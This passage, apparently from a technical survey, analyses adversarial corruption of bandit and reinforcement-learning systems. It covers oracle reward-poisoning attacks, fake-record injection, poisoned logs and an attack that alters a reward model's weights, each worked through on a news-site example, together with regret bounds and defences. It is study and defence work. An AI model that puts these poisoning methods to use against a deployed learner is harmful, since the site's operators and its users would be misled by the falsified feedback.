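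Regret without corruption can also be lower when rewards vary little. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) gives a best-of-both-worlds algorithm whose regret depends mainly on σ²/Δ, where σ² is the variance of an inferior action's reward. This helps in advertising, where few people click and the variance is therefore low. If two ads have click rates of 1% and 0.5%, the leading term of the bound is about 9·log T, compared with about 256·log T for the version of Tsallis-INF with the best leading constant. Under corruption, the bound again has the form U + √(UC). *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives bounds of this form for Markov decision processes with unknown transitions, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies how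 far they can be sharpened when actions share features.

### Who removed the factor K?

Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner that doesn't know C could limit its extra loss from corruption to C instead of KC. They showed that it could with a little extra knowledge, such as the smallest gap or the best action's average reward. It could also do so if it knew that all corruption came at the start, by restarting ordinary elimination each time the number of visits doubled and discarding the corrupted records.

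Corruption adds only C to the expected regret of Tsallis-INF. Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, showed that a learner can also limit the added regret to C with high probability. However, their regret bound without corruption is higher, because it treats every action as if it had the smallest gap. Suppose there are ten articles, one of which trails the best by 0.01 and eight by 0.5. The sum of 1/Δ over the inferior articles is 116, while K divided by the smallest gap is 1,000.

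*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) avoids this penalty with BARBAT, a variant of BARBAR. In BARBAR, an adversary who makes all actions look alike can make the next epoch up to K times longer. BARBAT fixes the epoch lengths in advance, at about K·λ·4^(m−1) visits for epoch m, and gives all the spare visits to the action that currently looks best. To hide a gap of Δ, the adversary must now corrupt one of these longer epochs, which takes up to K times as much corruption as before. The damage in the next epoch is then on the order of the corruption used, even if all K − 1 inferior actions look good.

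Hu and Chen say this answers Gupta and colleagues' question, but they weren't the first to reach a bound of this form. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) credits an earlier algorithm, Xu and Li's CBARBAR, with the same dependence on C and on the individual gaps. BARBAT's constants are still large. Its λ starts at about 2,800 for the news site, and the algorithm would show B on roughly 40% of the million visits.

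Liu, Wang and Fang study SAMBA, an existing algorithm that needs only a few additions and multiplications per round. When an action other than the current favourite earns a reward, SAMBA raises that action's probability by a small proportion. When the favourite earns one, SAMBA slightly lowers the probabilities of all the others. The part of its regret bound that doesn't depend on corruption has one factor of log T fewer than BARBAT's, but the part that does is C/Δ, which is ten times C for the news site. Liu, Wang and Fang call the result optimal because they treat the gap Δ as a constant. The step size must also stay below a limit that depends on the gap, here 0.2, so choosing it requires a rough idea of how small the gap might be.

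The table compares these bounds, leaving out constants. Δ_min is the smallest gap, the sums run over the inferior actions, and the high-probability bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

| Learner | Cost of corruption | Clean cost | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered race | K·C·Σ (log² T)/Δ | Σ (log² T)/Δ | High probability |
| BARBAR | K·C | Σ (log² T)/Δ | High probability |
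| Tsallis-INF | C | Σ (log T)/Δ | Average, one best action |
| Liu, Li and Li | C | K·(log² T)/Δ_min | High probability |
| BARBAT | C | Σ (log² T)/Δ, plus a term without T | Average |
| SAMBA | C/Δ_min | K·(log T)/Δ_min | Average, needs a limit on the gap |

For a single website with a moderate number of visits, Tsallis-INF has the most useful guarantee of these. Both 2025 papers object that it must solve an optimisation problem in every round. For an ordinary bandit problem this seems a minor drawback, since the only unknown is the number x, and Zimmert and Seldin report that a standard numerical method finds it in very few steps. Hu and Chen's more serious objection is that methods like Tsallis-INF are hard to adapt to the many systems that update their choices only in occasional batches or share the learning among several agents. BARBAT computes new probabilities only at the end of each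 epoch, and Hu and Chen prove bounds for versions of it in both settings.

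## How cheaply can an attacker who sees each action steer the learner?

Apart from some lower bounds, the bandit results so far concern a weak adversary, which has to move first. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, gave the attacker the last move instead. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner picks an action.
2. The environment produces a clean reward for it.
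3. The attacker, who sees both, subtracts any amount α from the reward.
4. The learner receives the altered reward, unaware of the change.

The size of the attack is the sum of |α| over the run. The attacker wants the learner to play one inferior action, the target, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, and wants the size of the attack to grow more slowly than T. Jun and colleagues have in mind large recommendation systems, where separate components choose an article, record the click and update the learner. An intruder could alter the records before they reach the learner.

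### The oracle attack

Suppose first that the attacker knows every action's true average reward. It leaves the target action's rewards unchanged, and whenever the learner plays another action, it lowers the reward enough to bring that action's average just below the target's. Jun and colleagues call this the *oracle attack*. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best action, so it learns to favor the target.

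On the news site, where 60% of visitors click on article A and 50% on B, the attacker wants the site to show B. It hides each click on A with probability one third, so A's recorded rate settles at 0.4. Suppose the site uses UCB, which adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the recorded rate of an article it has shown n times by visit t, and then shows the article with the higher total. B soon has so many showings that its bonus is negligible. The site therefore shows A only while 0.4 + √(2 ln T / n) exceeds 0.5, which allows about

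2 ln T / 0.1² ≈ 2,800 showings

in a million visits. The attacker hides an average of 0.2 clicks per showing, or about 550 in all. The site loses almost 100,000.

Hiding a larger share of the clicks costs less overall, because the learner gives up on A sooner:

| Share of A's clicks hidden | A's recorded rate | Showings of A | Clicks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.4 | 2,800 | 550 |
| Two thirds | 0.2 | 310 | 120 |
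| All | 0 | 110 | 66 |

However, the site's staff might notice a popular article with no recorded clicks. If the attacker instead deletes one click in three at random, the records look exactly like those of a site with no attack where A has a click rate of 0.4, so no statistical test on the records alone can detect the attack.

The attacker could instead add fake clicks to B, but this would take far more tampering. It must add an average of at least a tenth of a click per showing of B to make B look better than A, and if the attack works, the site shows B on almost every visit. That takes about 100,000 fake clicks in a million visits, and the number grows in proportion to T. If the attacker stopped, B's recorded rate would sink back towards 0.5 and the site would return to A. Lowering A's rewards takes much less tampering because the attacker acts only when the site shows A, which a successful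 attack makes rare.

### Fast learners are cheap to hijack

The oracle attack works on any learner with low regret. Let ε be the margin by which the attacker puts the other actions below the target, and Δ the largest true advantage that any of them has over it. In the altered problem, each play of a non-target action costs the learner at least ε. A learner whose regret on uncorrupted problems is at most R therefore plays these actions at most R/ε times, and the attacker pays at most Δ + ε each time on average. This gives

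attack cost ≤ (1 + Δ/ε) · R

For the news site, Δ and ε are both 0.1, so the attacker needs to hide at most 2R clicks. This also holds for Tsallis-INF. Its average regret on this site is at most about 750 clicks if nobody interferes, so the attacker needs to hide at most about 1,500 clicks on average to make it lose more than 99,000.

This is consistent with the guarantee for Tsallis-INF against a weak adversary. Such an adversary would use 0.2 units of budget on every visit to carry out the same attack, whether or not the site showed A, for a total of 200,000. When C is that large, a regret bound of order C is useless.

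Ma and Zhou (2023) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that an attacker can also steer learners built for rewards without fixed averages. If a learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the attacker can steer it with a total change to the rewards that also grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

A cleverer algorithm can't avoid the problem either. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves this by comparing two environments with d actions. In the first, nobody interferes, action 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and every other action gives 1/8. A learner with an average regret of at most R plays the inferior actions at most 8R times on average, so it plays at least one of them, say action 2, at most 8R/(d − 1) times on average. With probability at least one half, it plays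 action 2 at most 16R/(d − 1) times.

In the second environment, action 2 has a true reward of 3/8 and is the best choice, but the attacker lowers its reward to 1/8 whenever the learner plays it. The learner receives the same rewards as in the first environment, so it behaves the same way. With probability at least one half, the attacker therefore needs at most 16R/(d − 1) alterations of 1/4 each, a total of 4R/(d − 1), and the learner loses at least 1/8 in almost every round. A budget of order R/d is thus enough to force linear regret in at least one environment. More actions help this attacker, because a learner with low regret can try each one less often.

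Fast learners are therefore easy to hijack. A learner with logarithmic regret stops checking an action after a few bad results, so the attacker has few results to falsify. By contrast, BARBAR, with the constants in its proof, would show A and B equally often throughout the million visits with or without an attack. An attacker would have to hide 100,000 clicks to keep A's recorded rate at 0.4, and would gain nothing. The theorem of He and colleagues implies that a learner that can withstand a budget of C in every environment must have regret of at least order d·C in some environment where nobody attacks.

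### Attacking without the true averages

A real attacker wouldn't know the true click rates, but it sees every clean reward and can estimate them. Jun and colleagues use the margin

β(n) = √[(2σ²/n) · ln(π²Kn²/(3δ))]

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and K is the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of an action's first n clean rewards is within β(n) of the truth, for every action and every n. When the learner plays a non-target action, the attacker subtracts just enough to bring that action's recorded average down to the target's average minus 2β(n), where n counts plays of the target. One β allows for the target's average being too high at that moment, and the other for its being too low later on.

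An *ε-greedy* learner plays the action with the highest recorded average, except in occasional rounds when it picks one at random. The attack makes it play the target in every non-random round. If the chance of a random round falls in proportion to 1/t, the total corruption is of order log T. Against UCB, the attacker adds a fixed margin to outweigh the bonus for rarely played actions, and the total corruption is again of order log T.

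Jun and colleagues simulated both attacks with two actions. In 10,000 rounds, the ε-greedy learner played the inferior action 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. In 10 million rounds, UCB played the inferior action in all but two rounds under attack and 156 times without it.

These attacks are tailored to particular algorithms. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed one for an attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. It estimates an upper limit on each action's advantage over the target and subtracts that amount from every reward for the action. They state that the total change to the rewards is of order log T against any learner with logarithmic regret. This may not hold for every such learner, because the subtracted amount shrinks as the estimates improve, so the altered rewards have no fixed average and a regret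 guarantee that assumes fixed averages needn't cover them. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the attack changed rewards by slightly more in total than that of Jun and colleagues against ε-greedy, and by much more against UCB.

### The least an attacker must pay

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, worked out how much cheaper the attacks could become. Suppose UCB has played the better of two actions N times by the end of the run. Its bonus, in the version for noise of size σ, is 3σ√(ln T / N). To keep the learner on the target, the attacker must have lowered the action's average by about its true advantage Δ plus this bonus. Multiplying by N gives the total cost:

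N·Δ + 3σ√(N · ln T)

This is smallest at N = 1, so the best plan is a single large alteration, of order √(log T), made as early as possible. Zuo proved that an attacker whose alterations total less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1 fails in long runs, meaning that with probability 0.9 UCB still plays the better action in more than one round in 26.

Zuo also gave an attack that nearly reaches this limit without knowing T. Each time the learner returns to a non-target action, the attacker pushes that action's average reward further below the target's, by a margin that grows exponentially with the number of times the action has been played. As a result, the learner plays each non-target action only about ½·log log T times. In a simulation of a million rounds with Δ and σ both equal to 1, this attack changed rewards by a total of 15.9 units, compared with 241.7 for the earlier attack of Jun and colleagues.

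Thompson sampling, which picks actions by drawing random guesses of their average rewards, can be steered with the same total change to rewards as UCB, up to constants and small factors. Steering ε-greedy takes a total change at least on the order of Δ·log T, which in a long enough run is more than either of the other two requires. ε-greedy's random trials don't depend on past rewards, so the attacker can't prevent them by altering rewards and has to offset the clean reward that each trial of the better action adds.

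The attacker can keep the total alteration to order √(log T) only if there is no limit on the size of each alteration. Over a million rounds, the single alteration against UCB would be about 11σ plus Δ, which a simple outlier check would catch. An alteration like this is impossible on the news site, since a click can't count for less than zero. UCB shows A about 110 times there even if the attacker hides every click, and the total alteration remains of order log T.

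### Adding fake records

An attacker who controls only fake accounts can't alter genuine feedback, so *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) lets it add fake records instead. Each record can name any action, even one the learner hasn't just played, and must give a reward within the valid range.

Suppose the site has shown A 100 times and recorded 60 clicks. The attacker adds 210 fake visits in which A is shown but not clicked. A's recorded rate drops to 0.19, and its bonus stays below 0.30 for the rest of the million visits. The sum of the two stays below B's rate of 0.5, so UCB stops showing A. The attacker needs to know what the site has recorded for A but doesn't have to intercept anything.

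Zeng and colleagues prove that the number of fake records needed for such attacks on UCB grows more slowly than T, even if the attacker can add only a small batch at a time. They extend the analysis to Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. The proof requires the target's average reward to be clearly above the lowest valid reward, because fake records can't lower the other options' averages below that level. It therefore doesn't cover an article that nobody clicks on, but Zeng and colleagues cite a later attack that covers targets whose average equals the lowest valid reward.

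### Poisoned logs and reward models

Some sites collect clicks all day and update the learner at night, which gives an attacker time to alter the whole log at once. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) studies this attack on learners that use information about each visitor. The attacker chooses a kind of visitor and the action the learner should pick for that visitor.

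Liu and Shroff studied ordinary bandits. Their attacker alters logged rewards to put the target action ahead at the next update, while keeping the sum of the squared alterations as small as possible. Against ε-greedy and UCB, each condition is a linear inequality in the alterations, so standard software finds the best attack quickly. Every attack succeeded in 1,000 trials with five actions and 1,000 logged rounds. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the alterations were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on how much an attacker must alter bounded rewards to steer a learner that starts from logged data.

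An attacker can also alter the program that computes rewards from the log, without changing the log itself. Developers sometimes use bandit algorithms to find the best of several image generators, and a *reward model* scores the images. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) consider an attacker who knows the logged images and changes the reward model's weights before the bandit algorithm runs.

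In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of d features. To make UCB prefer one generator to another in a given round, the attacker must change the weights in a way that satisfies one linear condition. Dictating every choice in T rounds with K generators requires satisfying (T − K)(K − 1) conditions, or 194 for 100 rounds and three generators. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a suitable change almost surely exists when d exceeds the number of conditions. Under stronger assumptions about the data, the size of the required change shrinks roughly as 1/√d for fixed T and K. Images have many features, so a tiny change can be enough.

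The attacker has to calculate the change to the weights, since random changes had almost no effect. With two public scoring models and five image generators, the calculated attack had a success rate of at least 90% on about four prompts in five. Shuffling half of the log before the run made the attack much less successful, because the attacker plans for images in a particular order. The layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues gave no protection in a simulated test. Its guarantee covers a small total of corruption, but a changed reward model can alter every score, so the total grows in proportion to T.

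## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who sees each action?

A weak adversary must act before the learner picks an action, so a learner that picks at random makes it waste most of its budget. Suppose a news site shows each of ten articles on a tenth of its visits, and an attacker wants to hide the clicks on article A. A weak adversary must tamper with every visit on which A would earn a click if shown, and nine tenths of this tampering has no effect because the site shows another article. A strong adversary sees which article the site picks, so it can tamper only when A appears and do the same damage with a tenth of the budget.

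Wang and colleagues therefore rule out learners that rely on random choice, including BARBAR and Tsallis-INF, as defences against a strong adversary. A guarantee against such an adversary can't depend on anything it can get around by seeing the learner's actions.

### Wider margins

The earlier elimination algorithm that is given C meets this condition. It adds C/n to the margin of an article it has shown n times, and this extra margin covers any alterations that total C, even if the attacker inspects each record before deciding whether to alter it.

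With two articles, the extra loss was on the order of C. Wang and colleagues prove that with K articles, each inferior one adds a loss of this order, so the regret is on the order of

Σₐ (log T)/Δ(a) + K·C

Suppose visitors click on A in 60% of visits and on each of the other nine articles in 50%, and C is 100, so KC is 1,000. With the simplified margins used earlier, ordinary elimination loses about 5,000 clicks in a million visits when nobody attacks. With the wider margins, the loss is about 8,200 clicks without an attack and about 9,600 if someone hides 100 of A's clicks. The extra loss is a few times KC, so the hidden constant is small.

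No learner can avoid the factor K, even if it knows C. Suppose that visitors always click on one of the ten articles when it is shown and never click on the other nine. The attacker hides the first 100 clicks on the good article, so the site records no clicks until it has shown that article more than 100 times. After 500 visits, at least half of the articles have been shown 100 times or fewer. If the good article is among them, the site can't tell it from the others and has lost at least 400 clicks. In general, the learner loses about KC/2 in reward under this attack. A weak adversary would have to corrupt the good article's reward on all 500 visits, which takes five times the budget.

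### When the learner doesn't know C

Wider margins protect the site only against attacks within the budget they were set for. For a learner that doesn't know C, Wang and colleagues divide the run into phases that double in length, and lower the assumed budget as the phases get longer. With ten articles and a million visits, the assumed budget is 100 for the first 41,000 visits and then halves in each phase, down to 4 in the last.

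Once the assumed budget is below the true C, the algorithm may drop the best article. But in a phase of L visits, a budget of C can hide a gap of only about 2KC/L, so some article that is nearly as good survives. The assumed budget halves as the phases double, so the rest of the run is at most about C times as long as that phase. The loss is therefore on the order of (KC/L)·(CL) = KC², and the total regret, up to logarithmic factors, is on the order of

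√(KT) + K·C²

A much simpler rule gives a bound of the same form. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, point out that a learner can assume a budget of about √T. For K actions, the best choice is √(T/K), which is 316 here. If the true budget C is smaller, corruption adds at most about K·√(T/K) = √(KT), which is no more than the learner might lose without corruption. If C is larger, KC² exceeds T, so the bound holds automatically because a site can't lose more clicks than it has visits. The bound therefore limits losses substantially only when the true budget is well below √(T/K), and gives no useful limit above it.

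The table gives the part of each bound that depends on corruption, for K = 10 and without constants or logarithmic factors. Over a million visits, the √(KT) term adds about 3,200 to the last row.

| Adversary and learner | Cost of corruption | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | C | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strong, learner knows C | KC | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Strong, learner doesn't know C | KC² | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

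Over a million visits, an attacker who alters one record in a thousand has a budget of 1,000, which is √T. At that budget, the bound for unknown C allows a loss of ten million clicks, which is more than the number of visits, so it guarantees nothing.

No algorithm could remove the square without losing more clicks when nobody attacks. The previous section described how an attacker can force linear regret with a budget of the same order as the learner's clean regret. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for two actions. If a learner loses at most R on clean data with probability 1 − δ, and R is at most T/16, then in some environment an attacker with a budget of 2R can force linear regret with the same probability.

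Wang and colleagues use this to limit the form a regret bound can take. If a learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget C has regret of order T^α + C^β, an attacker with a budget of order T^α can force linear regret, so αβ must be at least 1. At α = 1/2, the lowest possible rate without an attack, β is at least 2. A learner that accepted a loss of order T^(3/4) without an attack, or about 32,000 clicks in a million visits, might reduce the attack term to C^(4/3), which is 10,000 for C = 1,000. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve this. They do give an algorithm with average regret of order √(KC)·T^(2/3), which in a million visits remains below T for budgets up to about 1,000 instead of 316.

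Knowing C doesn't avoid this limit, because a site with margins set for an attack budget of 1,000 loses on the order of KC = 10,000 clicks even if nobody attacks. No real operator knows an attacker's budget, so "known C" is best read as a level of protection that the operator chooses in advance, accepting the lost clicks.

Against a weak adversary, not knowing C worsens the regret bound much less. Liu and colleagues cite a general method, published by Chen-Yu Wei and others in 2022, that converts an algorithm that needs to know the weak adversary's budget into one that doesn't. The conversion multiplies the regret bound by about log T.

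### Two totals for one attack

Liu and colleagues also show that the weak and strong adversaries differ only in how one counts their corruption. Imagine that before each round t, the adversary writes down a plan that lists a corruption εₜ(a) for every action a. A strong adversary's reaction to the learner's choice is a plan of this kind, such as "if A appears, hide the click, and otherwise do nothing". It could write the plan before seeing the action and carry out the relevant line afterwards. Write aₜ for the action the learner takes. The two totals are

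C = Σₜ |εₜ(aₜ)|

C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |εₜ(a)|

A bound in terms of C is a guarantee against a strong adversary, and a bound in terms of C∞, the budget that earlier sections used, is a guarantee against a weak one. C∞ is never smaller than C, so a bound of order C implies one of order C∞, but the reverse is false.

The totals can differ by a factor of more than 300. For the oracle attack on the site that used UCB, C was about 550 and C∞ was 200,000.

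### Learning from shared features

Most sites have too many articles to learn about each one separately. In a *linear bandit*, a vector of d features describes each action, and the average clean reward of action a is ⟨a, θ⟩, a weighted sum of its features with unknown weights θ. A click on one article is then evidence about every article with similar features. On clean data, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee is on the order of d√T, regardless of the number of actions. For ten features and a million visits, that is about 10,000. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which every action has its own feature, so d = K.

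Corruption adds a term on the order of dC or √d·C∞, depending on how corruption is measured. With d = 100 features, each unit of corruption adds about 100 under the first measure and about 10 under the second. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves both rates up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on either rate in general.

The two factors come from the weights that the learner gives to its records. Suppose it draws action a with probability p(a), and let G = Σ p(a)·a·aᵀ. To estimate the reward of an action b, it averages the rewards it has recorded, multiplying each reward from an action a by the weight

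w(b, a) = bᵀ G⁻¹ a

The learner can choose the probabilities so that bᵀG⁻¹b is at most d for every action b, so no weight exceeds d in absolute value. The average of w(b, a)² over the learner's random draws equals bᵀG⁻¹b, so the root-mean-square weight is at most √d.

A strong adversary can save its budget for the records with the largest weights, so over m rounds it can shift the estimate for b by up to dC/m. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the learner draws an action, so the corruption gets an average weight and shifts the estimate by at most √d·C∞/m, apart from random error. The learner relies on this estimate for roughly the next 2m rounds, which adds regret on the order of dC under a strong adversary and √d·C∞ under a weak one.

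Suppose the features are ten yes/no properties, coded as +1 and −1. The site has one article for each of the 1,024 combinations and shows them equally often. The weight w(b, a) is then the number of features on which the two articles agree minus the number on which they differ. It ranges from −10 to 10 and is typically about 3 in magnitude. An attacker who wants to promote b gains the most by corrupting records of articles that are nearly identical to b or nearly its opposite. A weak adversary can't tell when the site will show such an article.

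If every article has its own feature, the weight is d for b's own records and zero for all others, so it averages 1. A weak adversary can then do damage only on the order of C∞, as in an ordinary bandit. The factor √d arises only when features overlap. For a strong adversary, the full factor d remains. Bogunovic and colleagues used d separate actions to prove that even a learner given the value of C cannot avoid a loss of order dC.

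To get the factor √d, the learner must also draw its actions at random. If it is deterministic, the adversary can work out the next action from the history and plan zero corruption for all the others. C∞ then equals C, so the lower bound of dC is also a lower bound of d·C∞. Bogunovic and colleagues' elimination algorithm plays each action a fixed number of times per phase and incurs a corruption term on the order of d^(3/2)·C. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also works in phases, but it draws every action afresh from p. It must be given dC or √d·C∞ to set its margins.

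### Giving less weight to uncertain records

A learner can calculate these probabilities in advance only if the list of actions stays the same. But news sites add articles all the time, and the right choice may depend on the visitor. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* covers the case where the available actions may change every round.

The standard algorithm, OFUL, fits θ to all past records by a form of least squares and plays the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus β·u(a). Here u(a) measures the learner's uncertainty about a:

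u(a) = √(aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a), where Σ = λI + Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ

The sum runs over past actions, and λ is a small constant. For an article with its own feature, u is about 1/√n after the article has been shown n times. A false record does the most harm when u is high, because few other records constrain the fit in that direction. Earlier analyses allowed for this by increasing β by order C. The larger bonus then applies in every round, and corruption adds on the order of C√T to the regret.

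He and colleagues instead reduce the influence of the risky records. When the learner plays an action with uncertainty u, its record enters the fit, and the matrix Σ, with weight

w = min{1, α/u}

A record's weight times its uncertainty is then at most α, so corruption of total size C can disturb the fit by at most αC, measured on the same scale as β. Setting α to √d/C limits this disturbance to √d. The learner already needs a β of about √d to allow for ordinary noise, so the bonus hardly has to grow.

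The drawback is that the learner gets less information from its uncertain records. The regret in a round is at most about 2βu, so the total depends on the sum of the uncertainties:

- In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most about √(dT). Multiplying by β = √d gives d√T.
- In rounds with reduced weight, w = α/u, so u = wu²/α. A standard result says that the sum of wu² is on the order of d, up to a logarithm. The uncertainties therefore add up to about d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by β gives dC.

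The total is d√T + dC, which is the best possible rate against a strong adversary, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and C = 100, α is about 0.03. For an article with its own feature and λ = 1, the first record would count for about 3% of a full one, and records would reach full weight after the article had been shown about 2,000 times.

If the learner doesn't know C, He and colleagues set α as if C were √T. This gives regret of order d√T for any true budget up to √T and no guarantee above that.

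A learner can do well without knowing C if the available actions vary enough at random from round to round. Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy learner, which always plays the action with the highest estimated reward. Under this condition, its regret grows only linearly with C, although it never explores on purpose. The attack that forces linear regret relies on the learner neglecting some action, but here the random variation keeps giving the learner data about every feature. He et al. call the condition stringent, and a site with a stable set of similar articles would probably not meet it.

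### When the rewards are adversarial too

So far θ has stayed fixed. Di and Gu consider an adversary that chooses a new θₜ in every round based on all earlier rounds, while a strong adversary with budget C corrupts the rewards that the learner sees. The corruption can't be treated as part of θₜ, because it can depend on the action drawn and because the learner is scored only on clean rewards.

Learners designed for changing rewards usually divide each observed reward by the action's probability, as Tsallis-INF does, and a strong adversary can exploit this. In the earlier two-article example, Tsallis-INF shows B with a probability of about 0.01% on the millionth visit. If the site does show B on that visit, one fake click shifts B's running total by about 10,000, while A's lead is about 100,000. Each further fake click has a smaller effect because B's probability recovers, but about ten would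 halve the lead. A weak adversary gains nothing from this amplification on average, because the site has only a 0.01% chance of showing B when the adversary fakes a click on it.

Liu and colleagues had dealt with the problem by using a learner whose sampling method keeps the weights bounded. Their regret bound was √(d³T) + dC. With 100 features and a million visits, the first term is already as large as the number of visits, so the bound is useless even without corruption.

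Di and Gu give each action i a radius rᵢ, which never decreases during the run. Their basic estimator divides the record of the drawn action j by rⱼ and adjusts the matrix G so that the estimates remain correct on average when the data are clean. They choose the radii so that a corruption of size c shifts the estimate for action i by at most c·rᵢ, whichever action the learner drew. A small correction to the estimator raises this bound to 3c·rᵢ.

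The radius of a rare action can still be large. For an action that shares no features with the others, it is at least one divided by the action's probability. But the learner knows the radius before it draws an action, so it can add a bonus of at least 3C·rᵢ to each action's estimated total, which is enough to offset anything the attacker could have done to make that action look bad. The bonuses add only on the order of dC to the learner's total regret, up to logarithmic factors, because a radius grows mainly when the learner seldom plays the action.

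The resulting regret is on the order of √(dT·log K) + dC for K actions and d√T + dC for a continuous range of them, again up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed set of actions, learning under strong corruption is therefore no harder when an adversary chooses the rewards than when the rewards have fixed averages. Di and Gu credit two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, with proposing the core algorithm and the main proof strategy.

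The constants in the proved bound are large. With ten features, a thousand articles and 99% confidence, the bound exceeds the number of visits until the run reaches about five million visits, even if C is zero. The learner also has to know C.

Computing time is another obstacle. Di and Gu replace a continuous range of actions with a fine grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and a million rounds, their formula allows up to about 10⁶³ grid points. Even with a short list of actions, the algorithm must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round, and nobody has proved that a fast method can solve it. It remains open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve d√T + dC for continuous actions.

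## What if the environment's dynamics are corrupted too?

The bandit results so far concern corrupted rewards, but in a Markov decision process the adversary can also corrupt the transitions between states. Most of the theory covers *episodic* problems, in which the learner acts for H steps and then starts again. For the news site, an episode could be a reader's session of ten pages, so H = 10. T is now the number of episodes.

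The adversary may change the environment itself or only the learner's record of it. For example, a hostile browser extension that inserts pop-ups annoys a site's readers, while an intruder who edits the site's log only makes them look annoyed. The regret bounds below cover an adversary that changes what happens during an episode, and the Q-learning results cover one that falsifies the record.

### One scale for rewards and transitions

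A budget has to measure false rewards and false transitions in the same unit. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this by comparing one-step value updates. They scale rewards so that each step earns at most 1/H and a whole episode at most 1. Let V(s′) be any guess at what each next state is worth. The *Bellman operator* 𝒯 turns this guess into a value for taking action a in state s:

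(𝒯V)(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Write 𝒯ₜ for the same update with the corrupted rewards and transitions of episode t. The corruption in that episode is

cₜ = H · max |(𝒯V)(s, a) − (𝒯ₜV)(s, a)|

where the maximum runs over all states, all actions and all guesses V between 0 and 1. The budget C is the sum of cₜ over the run. A policy's value comes from H such updates in a row, and each can shift it by at most the maximum, so corruption of size cₜ changes no policy's value by more than cₜ.

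Suppose a reader is either content or annoyed. A lurid headline shown to a content reader earns a click 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.06 on this scale, and annoys the reader half the time. If the adversary hides a third of these clicks, the average reward falls to 0.04 and cₜ = 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If it instead lowers the chance of annoyance from 0.5 to 0.2, the update changes most when V is 1 for a content reader and 0 for an annoyed one. In that case the update rises by 0.3, so cₜ = 3. Changes to transitions use more of the budget because the next state may determine all the remaining reward. Like the weak adversary's total C∞, this measure includes the corruption even if the site shows no lurid headline in that session.

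### Why adversarial rewards are easier than adversarial transitions

Suppose first that the adversary can change only the rewards, but has no budget limit. The probability q(s, a) that a fixed policy reaches state s and takes action a there is then the same in every episode, and the policy's value in episode t is Σ q(s, a)·rₜ(s, a). The learner can estimate q from experience, so only the rewards remain unpredictable, as in an adversarial bandit problem. Known algorithms achieve regret of order √T, multiplied by small powers of H and of the numbers of states and actions.

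If the adversary controls the transitions, q changes from episode to episode even for a fixed policy. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) shows how much regret this forces, depending on what the learner sees after each episode. The table gives the lowest regret the learner can guarantee with S states and A actions, compared with the best policy that depends only on the current state and step. It omits constants and, in the last row, logarithms and powers of H. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

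| Rewards seen | Transitions seen | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | √(H³ST·log A) |
| Own path only | All | Between √(H³SAT) and √(H³S²AT·log A) |
| All | Own path only | At least √(A^(H−1)·ST) |
| Own path only | Own path only | √(A^H·ST) |

The exponential rows extend a 2021 result by Yi Tian and colleagues for two states and two actions. The proof uses a kind of combination lock with a secret sequence of H actions. At every step of every episode, a coin toss decides which of the two states is the good one. The learner stays in the good state as long as it follows the secret sequence, and a single wrong action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. Because the labels are random, the learner can't tell from the state it sees whether it has made a mistake. Its only clue is the final reward, a coin toss with slightly better odds if it followed the whole sequence.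 The learner in effect faces a bandit problem with A^H actions, or about a million for two actions and 20 steps. If the labels stayed fixed, it could find the sequence one action at a time.

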